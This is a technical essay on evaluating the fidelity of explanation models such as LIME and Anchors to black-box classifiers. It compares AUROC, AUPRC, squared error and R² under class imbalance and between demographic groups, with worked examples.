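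In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) make the same point about a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave both areas unchanged, but doctors who followed the model would then advise even the women at highest risk against advanced surgery.

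A milder version of this problem appears in real fidelity results. When Balagopalan and colleagues used LIME to explain a logistic regression that predicts who passes the bar exam, AUROC was 100.0%, but accuracy for the worst-served racial group was 2 percentage points below the average. Every group would have had 100% accuracy if all of LIME's decisions had matched the regression's, so LIME's scores were in almost perfect order but some fell on the wrong side of 0.5.

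### What imbalance does to AUROC

AUROC compares one positive with one negative at a time, so changing the base rate, for example from 50% to 1%, does not change its expected value as long as the score distribution within each class stays the same. But its sampling error, the amount by which it varies from one test set to another, grows when one class is rare.

Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error of an AUROC of $A$ with $n_+$ positives and $n_-$ negatives:

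$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_+-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_--1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_+\,n_-}}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

$Q_1$ is the chance that two random positives both score above a random negative, and $Q_2$ is the chance that a random positive scores above two random negatives. For an AUROC of 0.9 and 1,000 cases, the formula gives:

| Positives | Negatives | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
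| 500 | 500 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.021 |
| 40 | 960 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 990 | 0.065 |

With 10 positives, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.77 to 1.03, past the maximum possible AUROC of 1. Hanley and McNeil warn that symmetrical intervals become inaccurate near 1. Collecting more negatives barely reduces the standard error, which is still 0.065 with 10 positives and 99,990 negatives. The simple expressions for $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ assume that scores follow exponential distributions. With normal distributions of equal variance, the standard error would be about 0.009 for 500 positives and 0.048 for 10, still a fivefold increase.

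Pinker (2018), in *Reporting accuracy of rare event classifiers*, simulated samples of 1,000 patients. Scores averaged 30 for patients who would die and 20 for the rest, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. As the share who would die fell from 50% to 2.5%, the average AUROC over 100 runs hardly changed, from 0.759 to 0.755, but its standard error rose from 0.001 to 0.005. Averaging 100 runs reduces the standard deviation tenfold, so the AUROC of a single test set at 2.5% would have a standard deviation of about 0.05.

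A noisy AUROC is easy to confuse with a biased one. Balagopalan and colleagues call AUROC "sensitive to degree of imbalance" when discussing a black box that predicted death for about 3% of patients. Their AUROC was noisy because the test set had roughly 60 such patients, and it was also noisy in the law-school data before they rebalanced it. But a low base rate does not in itself raise or lower the expected AUROC. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) similarly describes ROC curves as insensitive to the ratio of the classes, but suggests that a usable curve needs roughly 50 cases in each class, depending on how much certainty the evaluator wants.

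Stability across base rates is an advantage when comparing models. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* ranked six models on each of 156 data sets with different base rates. The variance of a model's rank was never above 0.42 under AUROC, but it was almost always above 1 under metrics that depend more on the base rate, such as F1 and intersection over union. Consistency is weak evidence of a metric's quality, however, because a metric could consistently rank models by something that does not matter to the user.

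AUROC is also unstable when the new negatives are easier than the old ones. If an evaluator adds 90 negatives to the ten inputs above, and the explanation model ranks all 90 at the bottom, the positives rank higher in 287 of 291 positive-negative pairs. AUROC rises from 0.81 to 0.99, even though the order of the original ten has not changed. An evaluator can therefore raise AUROC just by choosing test inputs that the black box obviously would not flag.

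### Precision, recall and the area under their curve

AUPRC also uses every threshold, but it is the area under the curve of precision against recall. It is usually calculated as average precision, which is the mean, over all positives, of the precision among inputs ranked at or above each one. In the ten-input ranking, precision is 1/1 at the first positive, 2/3 at the second and 3/6 at the third, so AUPRC is 0.72. Adding the 90 easy negatives would not change AUPRC, because they rank below every positive.

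Random scores have a precision equal to the base rate at every threshold, on average, so the chance level of AUPRC is the base rate. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) gives constant scores the same AUPRC. An AUPRC of 0.30 is therefore no better than chance if the black box flags 30% of inputs, but far above chance if it flags 1%. In Pinker's simulation, AUPRC fell from 0.753 to 0.118 as the base rate fell from 50% to 2.5%, although the two score distributions never changed. As a multiple of the base rate, it rose from 1.5 to 4.7. AUPRC figures from black boxes with different base rates are therefore not comparable, and a higher figure does not necessarily mean higher fidelity.

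The area under the precision-recall curve also depends on how it is calculated. The curve for a constant explanation model has one real point, where recall is 1 and precision equals the base rate. Some software adds a starting point at recall 0 and precision 1, and joins the two with a straight line. At a base rate of 4%, the area under that line is 0.52, while average precision gives the correct chance level of 0.04. *Precrec*, which describes a package for the statistical language R, warns that some tools neglect important aspects of these curves.

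The two areas can rank explanation models differently. At a base rate of 4%, the broad model has the higher AUROC (0.85 to 0.65), but the narrow model has the higher average precision (0.33 to 0.30) because all of its flags are correct. At a base rate of 50%, with the same recall and false positive rates, the broad model also has the higher average precision (0.83 to 0.65).

### How the two areas weight mistakes

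Many papers recommend AUPRC whenever classes are imbalanced. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, found 424 papers that make or repeat this recommendation. Of these, 167 cite nothing for it, and another 135 cite only papers that do not make it. McDermott and colleagues argue the recommendation is wrong because the two metrics penalize different mistakes most, and imbalance alone does not determine which mistakes matter.

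Their analysis begins by writing both areas in terms of false positives. Let $t$ be the score of a random positive, $\text{FPR}(t)$ the share of negatives that score above it, $q(t)$ the share of all inputs that do, and $b$ the base rate. Then:

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big]$$

$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-b)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{q(t)}\right]$$

AUROC averages the false positive rates found by setting the threshold at each positive's score, and it weights them equally. AUPRC divides each rate by the share of inputs above the threshold, so the same false positive rate counts ten times as much at a threshold that flags 1% of inputs as at one that flags 10%. False positives at the top of the ranking therefore lower AUPRC the most.

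The difference in weighting affects how much each area rises when a ranking improves. McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as a negative ranked immediately above a positive, and consider the effect of swapping the two. Each swap corrects one pair, so in the ten-input example it raises AUROC by 1/21, or 0.048, wherever it takes place. Swapping ranks 2 and 3 raises AUPRC by 0.111, but swapping ranks 5 and 6 raises it by only 0.033.

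Correcting a mistake higher in a ranking usually raises AUPRC more than correcting one lower down, but their theorem is too strong in stating that it always does. In a ranking of four negatives, five positives, one negative and one positive, from top to bottom, swapping the fourth negative with the positive just below it raises AUPRC by 0.0083. Swapping the last negative with the last positive raises it by 0.0091. Such exceptions occur where precision rises further down the list.

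The last of the three theorems concerns two groups with different base rates. If positives are rare in one group, a well-calibrated model (one whose probabilities match actual frequencies) gives most of that group low scores. The top of the ranking then consists mainly of people from the other group, and improvements there raise AUPRC more than improvements lower down. McDermott and colleagues prove that as the first group's base rate approaches zero, the swap that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly involve two people from the other group.

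On its own, this limit does little to separate AUPRC from AUROC. In a test set of fixed size, the low-rate group's scores all approach zero too, so almost every remaining mistake is in the other group, and even a randomly chosen swap would fall there. A practical comparison needs base rates that differ by a realistic amount.

### Experiments with two groups

McDermott and colleagues used artificial data with two groups, one 5% positive and the other 1% positive, and a starting AUROC of about 0.85. In one experiment, they corrected mistakes one at a time for 50 steps. In another, they repeatedly shuffled nearby scores at random and kept whichever version had the best AUROC or the best AUPRC. Both experiments used 20 random data sets.

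Optimizing AUROC improved the ranking for both groups. Optimizing AUPRC improved it mainly for the group with more positives, and in the shuffling experiment the other group's AUROC fell. The shuffling result is the stronger evidence, because the first experiment did not search for the swap that raised AUPRC most. It always corrected the highest-scoring mistake, which assumes the conclusion of the paper's theorem. The groups were also small, with 100 people in each, and at a 1% base rate the group with fewer positives had about one per data set.

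They then made eight comparisons on real data, comparing groups by sex and by race in each of four datasets, which covered income, reoffending, the bar exam and deaths in intensive care. For each comparison, they trained many models with XGBoost, a method that combines decision trees, and gave the group with more positives between 1 and 50 times its normal weight. They checked whether the models with the highest overall AUPRC tended to favour that group more than the models with the highest overall AUROC did.

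The results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates. Where the rates differed more, AUPRC favoured the group with more positives more strongly than AUROC did. Across the eight comparisons, the size of this effect had a rank correlation of 0.905 with how unequal the base rates were. The trend is strong, but it comes from only four data sets, each used twice. The largest ratio between two groups' base rates was 2.8, for income by sex, compared with 5 in the artificial data. In the bar-exam data, most people in every group were positive, so those comparisons provide little evidence about rare positives.

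These experiments used true labels, but the formulas apply equally to fidelity. Choosing an explanation model by its AUPRC may therefore favour one that imitates the black box best for the people it flags most often.

### The case for AUPRC on rare classes

*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) argues that ROC plots can mislead readers when negatives greatly outnumber positives. With 990 negatives and 10 positives, a seemingly small false positive rate of 1% produces about 10 false positives, roughly as many as there are positives to find.

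Suppose an explanation model ranks 10 negatives first, then all 10 positives, then the other 980 negatives. Its AUROC is 0.99, but its AUPRC is only 0.33. Someone who examined the ten highest-scoring inputs to learn what the black box flags would see only inputs it doesn't flag. A high AUROC can hide the same failure in explanations of rarely active neurons.

Pinker describes a deep-learning model that predicted death within 24 hours with an AUROC of 95%, in a population where 2.3% of patients died in that time. Pinker argues that the public would wrongly conclude that a patient flagged by the model has a 95% chance of dying. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) estimates that when predicting violent crime with an AUROC of 0.70, about 70% of flags are correct at a base rate of 50%, but only about 10% at a base rate of 3%.

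AUPRC also has an advantage when the evaluator decides how many negatives to include. Sofaer, Hoeting and Jarnevich (2019), in *The area under the precision‐recall curve as a performance metric*, study models that predict where a species lives. Extending the map far beyond the species' range adds many easy negatives, which AUPRC largely ignores. But they caution that no metric gives an absolute score comparable across data sets.

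Defenders of AUROC reply that low precision does not make it wrong. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulation and a biological case study to argue that the usual complaint misinterprets the difference between the two curves. Van Calster and colleagues see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". They argue that AUPRC is lower on rare classes because it measures something else, and that it mixes ranking quality with the base rate. They also object that AUPRC has no clear interpretation, which Pinker concedes.

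*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) still recommends precision-recall curves for severe imbalance, and *VAE-Inf* (2026) cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for the view that AUROC can mislead because the common class may dominate it. That explanation is mistaken, since every pair AUROC compares contains one input from each class. The better argument is that AUROC barely changes when a few negatives move above all the positives in the ranking. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) more accurately says that AUROC favours neither class but does not reflect the number of errors, while AUPRC emphasizes the positive class and can fall sharply as that class becomes rarer.

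*Evaluating link prediction* (2025) compared methods for predicting missing connections in networks, using test sets with ten negatives for each positive. In many of the networks, AUROC and AUPRC ranked the methods quite differently, so the choice of metric can change which method appears better.

McDermott and colleagues accept that AUPRC suits some tasks, such as choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests, where false positives near the top of the ranking waste money and fairness between groups is not a concern. They prefer AUROC when missed positives are harmful or when nobody knows yet how people will use the model. By the same reasoning, AUPRC suits an explanation model whose users look only at its highest-scoring cases, while AUROC is better for one meant to describe the black box's behaviour in general.

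Neither area helps a user who can tolerate only a certain share of wrong flags. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC for this purpose because a small false positive rate can still produce many wrong flags. It also rejects AUPRC, which is based on the smallest share of flags that are wrong at each level of recall, because this user needs the highest recall at a given share of wrong flags. The paper instead uses an area based on the highest recall a model can achieve while keeping that share below a limit.

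## Errors in predicted probabilities, and the inputs they are measured on

AUROC and AUPRC depend only on the order of scores, so they cannot show whether an explanation model gives a patient the same risk of dying as the black box does. Evaluators usually use squared error, or a score derived from it such as R², to measure how closely the probabilities match. Both depend heavily on how much the black box's output varies across the test inputs, and for local explanation models the evaluator often generates those inputs.

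### Squared error and skill scores

The squared error of an explanation model $E$ is

$$D(E,B) = \mathbb{E}\big[(E(X)-B(X))^2\big]$$

where $B$ is the black box's probability and $X$ is a random input from the evaluation distribution. The square root of $D$, the root mean squared error (RMSE), is easier to read because it is on the same scale as the probabilities.

One reason to square the difference between the two models' outputs is that the result measures how much worse the explanation model would forecast than the black box, on average, if the black box's probabilities were exactly right. This holds when forecasts are judged by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Suppose the black box outputs 0.8 for an event, the explanation model outputs 0.6, and the true chance is 0.8. The black box's expected Brier score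 is then 0.16 and the explanation model's is 0.20. The gap of 0.04 equals the squared difference between their outputs, and Burger shows that this equality holds for any two probabilities.

A squared error has no obvious scale, so Burger also reports a skill score, an idea from weather forecasting:

$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{D(E,B)}{D(r,B)}$$

Here $r$ is a reference predictor, such as a constant, tested on the same inputs. A skill of 1 means perfect agreement with the black box, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative value means a larger error than the reference.

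R² is a skill score whose reference is the black box's mean output $\bar{B}$ over the $n$ test inputs:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(B(x_i)-E(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(B(x_i)-\bar{B}\big)^2}$$

Predicting a constant $c$ gives a mean squared error equal to the variance of the black box's output plus $(c-\bar{B})^2$, so the best constant is the mean, $\bar{B}$. R² uses this mean as its baseline, so it is never higher than the skill score against any other constant. For black boxes that predict quantities, *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees* (2020) divides the RMSE by the standard deviation of the black box's outputs, which gives $\sqrt{1-R^2}$.

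The size of an improvement in RMSE depends on the reference method. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* proposes a method that fits several connected line segments per feature, and reports an average RMSE 64.8% below LIME's. But LIME can be a very weak reference. For a neural network trained on breast-cancer data, LIME's average RMSE at its default settings was 0.985. A constant output of 0.5 would have had an RMSE of at most 0.5, because every probability is within 0.5 of it. The new method's RMSE of 0.287 is clearly better than LIME's, but without the error of the best constant, readers cannot tell how much of the network's behaviour it reproduced.

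### Small errors on rare classes

If the black box outputs only 0 or 1, the constant prediction with the lowest squared error is the base rate $b$, and its error is $b(1-b)$. At a base rate of 4%, always predicting 0.04 gives a squared error of only 0.0384. The table compares this baseline with an explanation model whose squared error is 0.03.

| Base rate | Squared error of the best constant | Skill at a squared error of 0.03 |
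|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | −2.03 |
| 4% | 0.0384 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.88 |

The same error means that the explanation model imitates closely at a base rate of 50%, does slightly better than a constant prediction at 4%, and does much worse than a constant prediction at 1%.

Real black boxes usually output less extreme probabilities, which makes a constant prediction even harder to beat. If a black box outputs 0.6 for the 4% of cases it flags and 0.02 for the rest, the best constant has a squared error of 0.013. An explanation model with an error of 0.03 has a skill of about −1.3.

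R² corrects the baseline but does not give the rare class more weight. For one black box and one set of inputs, the denominator of R² is fixed, so R² ranks explanation models exactly as squared error does. The effect is clearest for a black box that outputs 0 or 1. If $e_+$ is the explanation model's squared error on the black box's positives and $e_-$ its squared error on the negatives, then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{e_+}{1-b} - \frac{e_-}{b}$$

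At a base rate of 4%, the formula multiplies $e_+$ by 1.04 and $e_-$ by 25. In the 1,000-case example, R² is 0.27 for the narrow model, which has no wrong flags, −0.04 for the constant model, and −0.51 for the broad model, which has many wrong flags. Accuracy ranks the models in the same order. The constant model scores slightly below zero because it outputs 0 instead of the best constant, 0.04.

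### Where the black box is nearly flat

When the black box's output barely changes across the test inputs, the denominator of R² is close to zero, so small errors produce extreme scores. Suppose the black box's probabilities around one patient have a standard deviation of 0.001, and the explanation model is 0.002 too high everywhere. An error of 0.2 percentage points is too small to matter, but R² is −3. If the output is constant, R² is undefined, so Burger defines skill only where the reference makes some error.

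Random sampling adds to the problem. Imagine a black box that outputs 1 for about one in 1,000 perturbed inputs (altered copies of the input under explanation) and 0 for the rest. The explanation model correctly outputs 1 for the rare inputs but outputs 0.02 for all the others. An evaluator who tests it on 1,000 perturbed inputs might get any of these results:

| Rare inputs in the sample | Chance of this sample | R² |
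|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | undefined |
| 1 | 37% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.87 |

Nothing about either model differs between the rows.

This instability matters when evaluators average R² over many explained inputs, as *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) does for LIME. R² cannot exceed 1 but has no lower limit, so a few very low scores can dominate the mean. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, report a case where LIME's mean R² was 0.10 with a standard deviation of 1.05, which is possible only if some scores were below −1. A median is less sensitive to such scores. Evaluators can also divide the sum of the squared errors for all explained inputs by the sum of the constants' squared errors, then subtract the result from 1.

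Raw error has the opposite weakness, because it looks excellent wherever the black box's output barely changes. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, the new method's RMSE for a naive Bayes classifier on the breast-cancer data rises from 0.004 in the smallest neighbourhood to 0.179 in one ten times as wide, then drops to 0.001 in the widest, which is about four times as wide again. The error probably drops because almost all inputs in the widest neighbourhood are far from any real patient, and the classifier gives them nearly the same probability. A constant prediction might have done just as well there, but the paper does not report that baseline.

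### How the evaluation distribution sets the score

An evaluator who generates test inputs also decides how common each class will be, often without noticing. Suppose a black box flags every input with a certain feature above 0, and the input to explain has a value of −2 for that feature. The evaluator creates test inputs by adding normally distributed noise to this value.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Base rate | Squared error of the best constant |
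|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003% | 0.00003 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.022 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 31% | 0.21 |

Increasing the noise from 1 to 2 multiplies the base rate by seven and the constant's squared error by six, although the black box and the explained input stay the same.

The test inputs also determine how much each region counts. If $A_1, \dots, A_K$ are regions that together make up the neighbourhood, $\mu(A_k)$ is the share of test inputs in region $k$, and $D_k$ is the squared error there, then

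$$D(E,B) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mu(A_k)\,D_k$$

A large error in a region with few test inputs barely affects the total. Burger tested how much this matters on a standard two-feature problem in which the two classes form interlocking half-moons. Burger trained a small neural network on 2,000 points, then picked 50 random inputs for which it predicted a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. For each input, the explanation model was a logistic regression fitted to 3,000 noisy copies of that input and tested on 4,500 new copies. The reference for the skill score was the network's mean output over the copies used for fitting.

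| Distance from the explained point | Share of test inputs | Squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 (inner) | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 (middle) | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more (outer) | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The explanation models imitated the network worst in the region they were meant to explain. Because that region contained only 4.3% of the test inputs, even perfect agreement there would have lowered the overall error from 0.0536 to just about 0.049.

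Skill was low near the explained points partly because the reference had a lower error there. Dividing the errors in the table by 1 minus the skill suggests that the reference's squared error was roughly 0.15 in the inner region and 0.21 overall. These figures are approximate because Burger averaged 50 separate skill scores. R² in the inner region would be no higher than 0.258, and probably lower, because R² would use the mean of that region alone as its reference.

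Burger's logistic regressions learned from the network's classes. Training them on its probabilities instead gave an inner error of 0.1093, so the information lost by using classes does not explain the poor fit. The choice of output for testing made a much larger difference, with an inner error of 0.2025 when measured against the network's classes. A constant output of 0.5 would have had an error of 0.25 on that test.

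The gap is this large partly because of how the experiment was designed. All 50 points lay on the boundary between the classes, where the network's output changes fastest. The noise had a standard deviation of 1 in each feature, equal to the radius of each half-moon, so the "neighbourhoods" covered much of the data. For an input deep inside one class, the error would probably be smallest near that input, where the network's output hardly changes.

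### Test inputs that could not exist

Some generated inputs are unusual or impossible, and agreement on them may be irrelevant to someone who wants to understand decisions about real cases. Burger added normally distributed noise to five numerical features of people in the income data. About 73% of the generated inputs broke a physical constraint, mostly because they had a negative capital gain or loss. Both amounts are zero for many people, and adding symmetrical noise to both makes at least one negative 75% of the time. Preserving the correlations between features did not help.

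Burger also compared ways of generating inputs for LIME, using a random forest and 250 people from the same data set. LIME's squared error on the 50 real people most similar to the one under explanation was 0.017 when it learned from its own perturbed inputs, and 0.006 when it learned from similar real people. This shows that a good score on generated inputs may not carry over to real ones. It does not show that LIME's inputs are worse for every purpose, because the test favoured the version that learned from the same kind of inputs it was tested on.

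Similar errors do not guarantee similar explanations either. When Burger shuffled the features of the nearby real people, the squared error stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, but the most important feature changed in up to 20% of explanations. Drawing a new sample without shuffling changed it in 8%.

### Local fidelity

Evaluators can test only inside a small region so that an average over other inputs doesn't hide the errors there. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) defines local fidelity as agreement, measured by AUROC, on inputs spread evenly through a ball around the explained input. The ball isn't used to fit the explanation model, so evaluators can apply the same test to different methods.

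On half-moon data with a random forest as the black box, LIME's local fidelity was much lower in small balls than in large ones. LIME's boundaries had similar slopes for different inputs, even where the forest's boundary ran in different directions. Laugel and colleagues attribute this to LIME's sampling. By default, LIME samples inputs across the whole data set and relies on weights alone to make the explanation local. Features that matter everywhere can then obscure those that matter only near the explained input.

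Their alternative searches outwards from the explained input until it finds the nearest input with a different class. It then samples evenly around that input, so that both classes appear, and fits a linear model. Its average local fidelity ranged from 0.79 to 0.98 across the half-moons and four real data sets, compared with 0.64 to 0.89 for LIME. Narrowing LIME's weights helped less. On credit-card default data, it raised local fidelity from 0.67 to 0.70, while sampling near the boundary raised it to 0.85.

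However, a small ball may contain only one class, which leaves AUROC undefined. Laugel and colleagues list a radius too small to reach the decision boundary as one of the remaining problems. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) uses the same kind of ball but measures the share of inputs on which the two models predict the same class. That share is always defined, but in a ball with one class, an explanation model that always predicts that class scores 100%. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) reports the agreement rate separately for each class at several radii, which makes a missing class obvious.

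### When the neighbourhood shrinks too far

Gaudel and colleagues found that shrinking the neighbourhood can make LIME's linear explanations less faithful, even though any smooth black box is almost linear close up. They explained a random forest that classifies wines and gradually reduced LIME's kernel width, which controls how fast sample weights fall with distance from the explained input. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient in one explanation was zero, so the explanation model was constant. Nearly all the weight was on the explained input itself, and one input provides no information about how the prediction changes.

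Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, calculate how small LIME's weights become for images. LIME divides an image into segments and hides each one with a probability of one half. With 20 segments and the default kernel width of 0.25, an image with half its segments hidden has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Even with only one segment hidden, the weight is about $10^{-7}$, and only about two in 100,000 samples have at most one hidden segment. LIME also penalizes large coefficients, and this penalty outweighs the tiny weighted errors, which pushes the coefficients towards zero.

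Both papers propose drawing the samples locally and weighting them equally. For a neural network trained on the reoffending data, Gaudel and colleagues' version had a mean R² of 0.79, compared with 0.31 for LIME. The two methods define their neighbourhoods differently, so R² alone is weak evidence of an improvement. A more convincing test used a logistic regression on the same data, for which the important features were known. The new version identified all of them and LIME identified 52%.

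The new version did not clearly improve R² for decision trees and random forests. These models' output is constant within each small region, so in a small enough neighbourhood the correct linear explanation has coefficients of zero. Such an explanation is faithful but useless, and Gaudel and colleagues suggest using a wider neighbourhood or a rule instead.

As a neighbourhood shrinks, squared error can improve while R² gets worse. If a black box's probability changes by 0.2 per unit of a feature, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to that feature gives the probability a standard deviation of 0.2. Reducing the noise to 0.1 lowers this to 0.02, so even a constant prediction at the mean has an RMSE of only 0.02. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, LIME's RMSE for a naive Bayes wine classifier fell from 0.848 in the widest neighbourhood to 0.009 in the narrowest. Without a reference such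 as a constant's RMSE, that improvement does not show that LIME had learned how the features affect the classifier.

### Anchors and the empty rule

A linear explanation does not show how far from the explained input it applies. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) addresses this with rules called anchors. An anchor is a set of conditions that the explained input satisfies and that almost always lead to the same prediction, whatever the other features are. For a model that classifies reviews by sentiment, the words "not" and "bad" together can be an anchor for a positive prediction.

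Let $x$ be the explained input, $Z$ a random perturbed input and $A$ a rule. With $B$ now standing for the black box's predicted class, the two measures of a rule are

$$\text{precision}(A) = P\big(B(Z)=B(x) \mid Z \text{ satisfies } A\big)$$

$$\text{coverage}(A) = P\big(Z \text{ satisfies } A\big)$$

Precision here is accuracy-based fidelity, measured only on the inputs that the rule covers. *MAnchors* (2025) uses precision and coverage together to measure faithfulness.

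For tabular data, the method generates inputs by fixing the features named in the rule and taking the rest from real records. The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to every input, and adds the condition that raises precision most. It repeats this until the samples show with high confidence that precision has reached a threshold, usually 95%. If several rules qualify, the method chooses the one with the highest coverage.

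The empty rule's precision is the share of perturbed inputs with the same class as the explained input. The logistic regression in the intensive-care example predicts survival for 96% of patients. If the perturbed inputs have the same mix, then for every patient predicted to survive, the empty rule has a precision of 96% and a coverage of 100%. It passes the 95% test and no rule can have higher coverage, so the best anchor is "whatever the patient's details, predict survival", which is the constant explanation model again.

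Seldon warns in *Anchors*, the documentation for a popular open-source implementation, that empty anchors are typical of very imbalanced data sets. Seldon interprets an empty anchor to mean that no particular features are needed for the prediction to hold. This correctly describes the black box's behaviour on the perturbed inputs, but it can mislead an evaluator who averages precision over many anchors. In the intensive-care example, 96% of patients could have an empty anchor, each with apparently excellent precision.

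*Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) defines an anchor as non-empty, but this does not solve the problem, because a single condition unrelated to the black box's output, such as being admitted on a Tuesday, would also have a precision of about 96%. An empty rule is the shortest possible, and the same paper points out that the default software looks for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the highest coverage.

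The same threshold can be nearly impossible to reach for the rarer class. Seldon's *Anchor explanations for income prediction* explains a random forest trained on data in which about a quarter of people earn more than $50,000. For a person predicted to earn less than that, two conditions (separated and female) gave 95% precision. For a person predicted to earn more, the software found no valid anchor. Its best attempt had seven conditions, including being married, white and over 37, and gave 71% precision.

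The difference in starting points explains much of this. By the odds formula for precision, a rule has to multiply the odds of its class by about 6 to raise precision from 75% to 95%, but by 57 to raise it from 25% to 95%. Starting from 4%, the share of intensive-care patients predicted to die, the factor would be 456. The two income rules are easier to compare if precision is rescaled so that the empty rule scores 0 and a perfect rule scores 1. The rules then score about 0.80 and 0.61, if the forest's predictions have the same class mix as the data. The rule for the high earner is still worse, but it explains far more than an empty rule with 96% precision.

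### Balanced neighbourhoods

Seldon suggests balancing the data so that anchors exist for both classes. An empty rule cannot pass a 95% threshold if half of the perturbed inputs belong to each class. Ribeiro and colleagues used balanced versions of three data sets in their tabular examples. In the income data, they found an anchor for high earners with three conditions: living in the United States, being married and working more than 45 hours a week.

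Other methods generate a neighbourhood in which the classes are already balanced. LORE, which Guidotti and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a genetic algorithm that repeatedly alters and recombines inputs and keeps the most suitable ones. It produces two groups of inputs, both selected for resembling the explained input, one with the same predicted class and the other with a different class. LORE then fits a decision tree to both groups and extracts from it a rule for the prediction and examples of changes that would reverse the prediction. *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees* found that LORE's trees matched the black box's classes more often than LIME's linear models did.

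Balancing can greatly raise or lower the reported score, depending on where the explanation model makes its errors. The next table compares two invented explanation models of a black box that outputs 0 or 1. Both have a squared error of 0.03 at a base rate of 4%.

| | Errors mostly on the rare class | Errors spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on black-box positives | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Squared error on black-box negatives | 0.015 | 0.03 |
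| Squared error at a 4% base rate | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Skill at a 4% base rate | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Squared error at a 50% base rate | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Skill at a 50% base rate | 0.19 | 0.88 |

On the original mix, neither squared error nor skill distinguishes the two models. On the balanced mix, the first model's squared error rises nearly sevenfold, while its skill hardly changes. The second model's squared error stays the same, and its skill rises from 0.22 to 0.88. Balancing therefore helps find explanation models that fail on the rare class, but scores from a balanced test are not comparable with scores from the original mix.

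Balancing the classes inflates the precision of rules that predict the rare class. Suppose a rule for predicting death has a precision of 95% when the perturbed patients are split evenly between the classes. In the original mix, the black box predicts death for 4% of patients. If the rule covers the same share of each class there, its precision is only 44%. The precision of a rule for predicting survival would instead rise from 95% to 99.8%. The precision of the income anchor with three conditions would fall from 95% to about 86% if the black box predicted high income for a quarter of the perturbed people.

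An evaluator who balances a test set by resampling can undo the effect by reporting the error for each class and the original base rate. For any base rate $b$, the overall squared error is $b\,e_+ + (1-b)\,e_-$, where $e_+$ and $e_-$ are the squared errors on the positive and negative classes. This correction does not work for LORE or for sampling around the boundary, because these methods also change which inputs represent each class. Predictions are usually harder to imitate on inputs near the boundary than on typical members of either class, so reweighting the classes cannot recover the error on the original inputs. Measuring that error requires a second test set with the original mix of inputs.

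## Comparing fidelity between groups of people

An explanation model with high average fidelity can still match the black box well for women and badly for men. Balagopalan and colleagues call such a difference a fidelity gap. They measured gaps by accuracy, AUROC and mean error, and the three metrics often gave conflicting results, partly because the black box usually predicts the positive class more often for one group than for another. Comparing groups therefore has the same pitfalls as comparing data sets with different base rates.

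### How the audit worked

The audit used four data sets:

| Data set | Records | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | 2, by sex |
| Passing the bar exam | 20,427 | 5, by race |
| Death in intensive care | 21,139 | 2, by sex |
| Reoffending | 6,150 | 2, by race |

Half of each data set went to training the black boxes, 30% to training the explanation models, 10% to tuning them and 10% to testing. The black boxes were a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer. LIME and SHAP provided local explanations, and a GAM and a shallow decision tree provided global ones. No model used the attribute that defined the groups, either race or sex, as an input. The published figures are averages over five repetitions.

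Let $F$ be fidelity on the whole test set, $F_j$ fidelity in group $j$, and $G$ the number of groups. The first measure is the maximum gap from the average:

$$\Delta = \max_j\,(F - F_j)$$

This is how far a reader who knows only the average would overestimate fidelity for the worst-served group. The second measure is the mean gap between groups, which averages the absolute difference over every pair:

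$$\Delta^{\text{group}} = \frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{j<k}\big|F_j-F_k\big|$$

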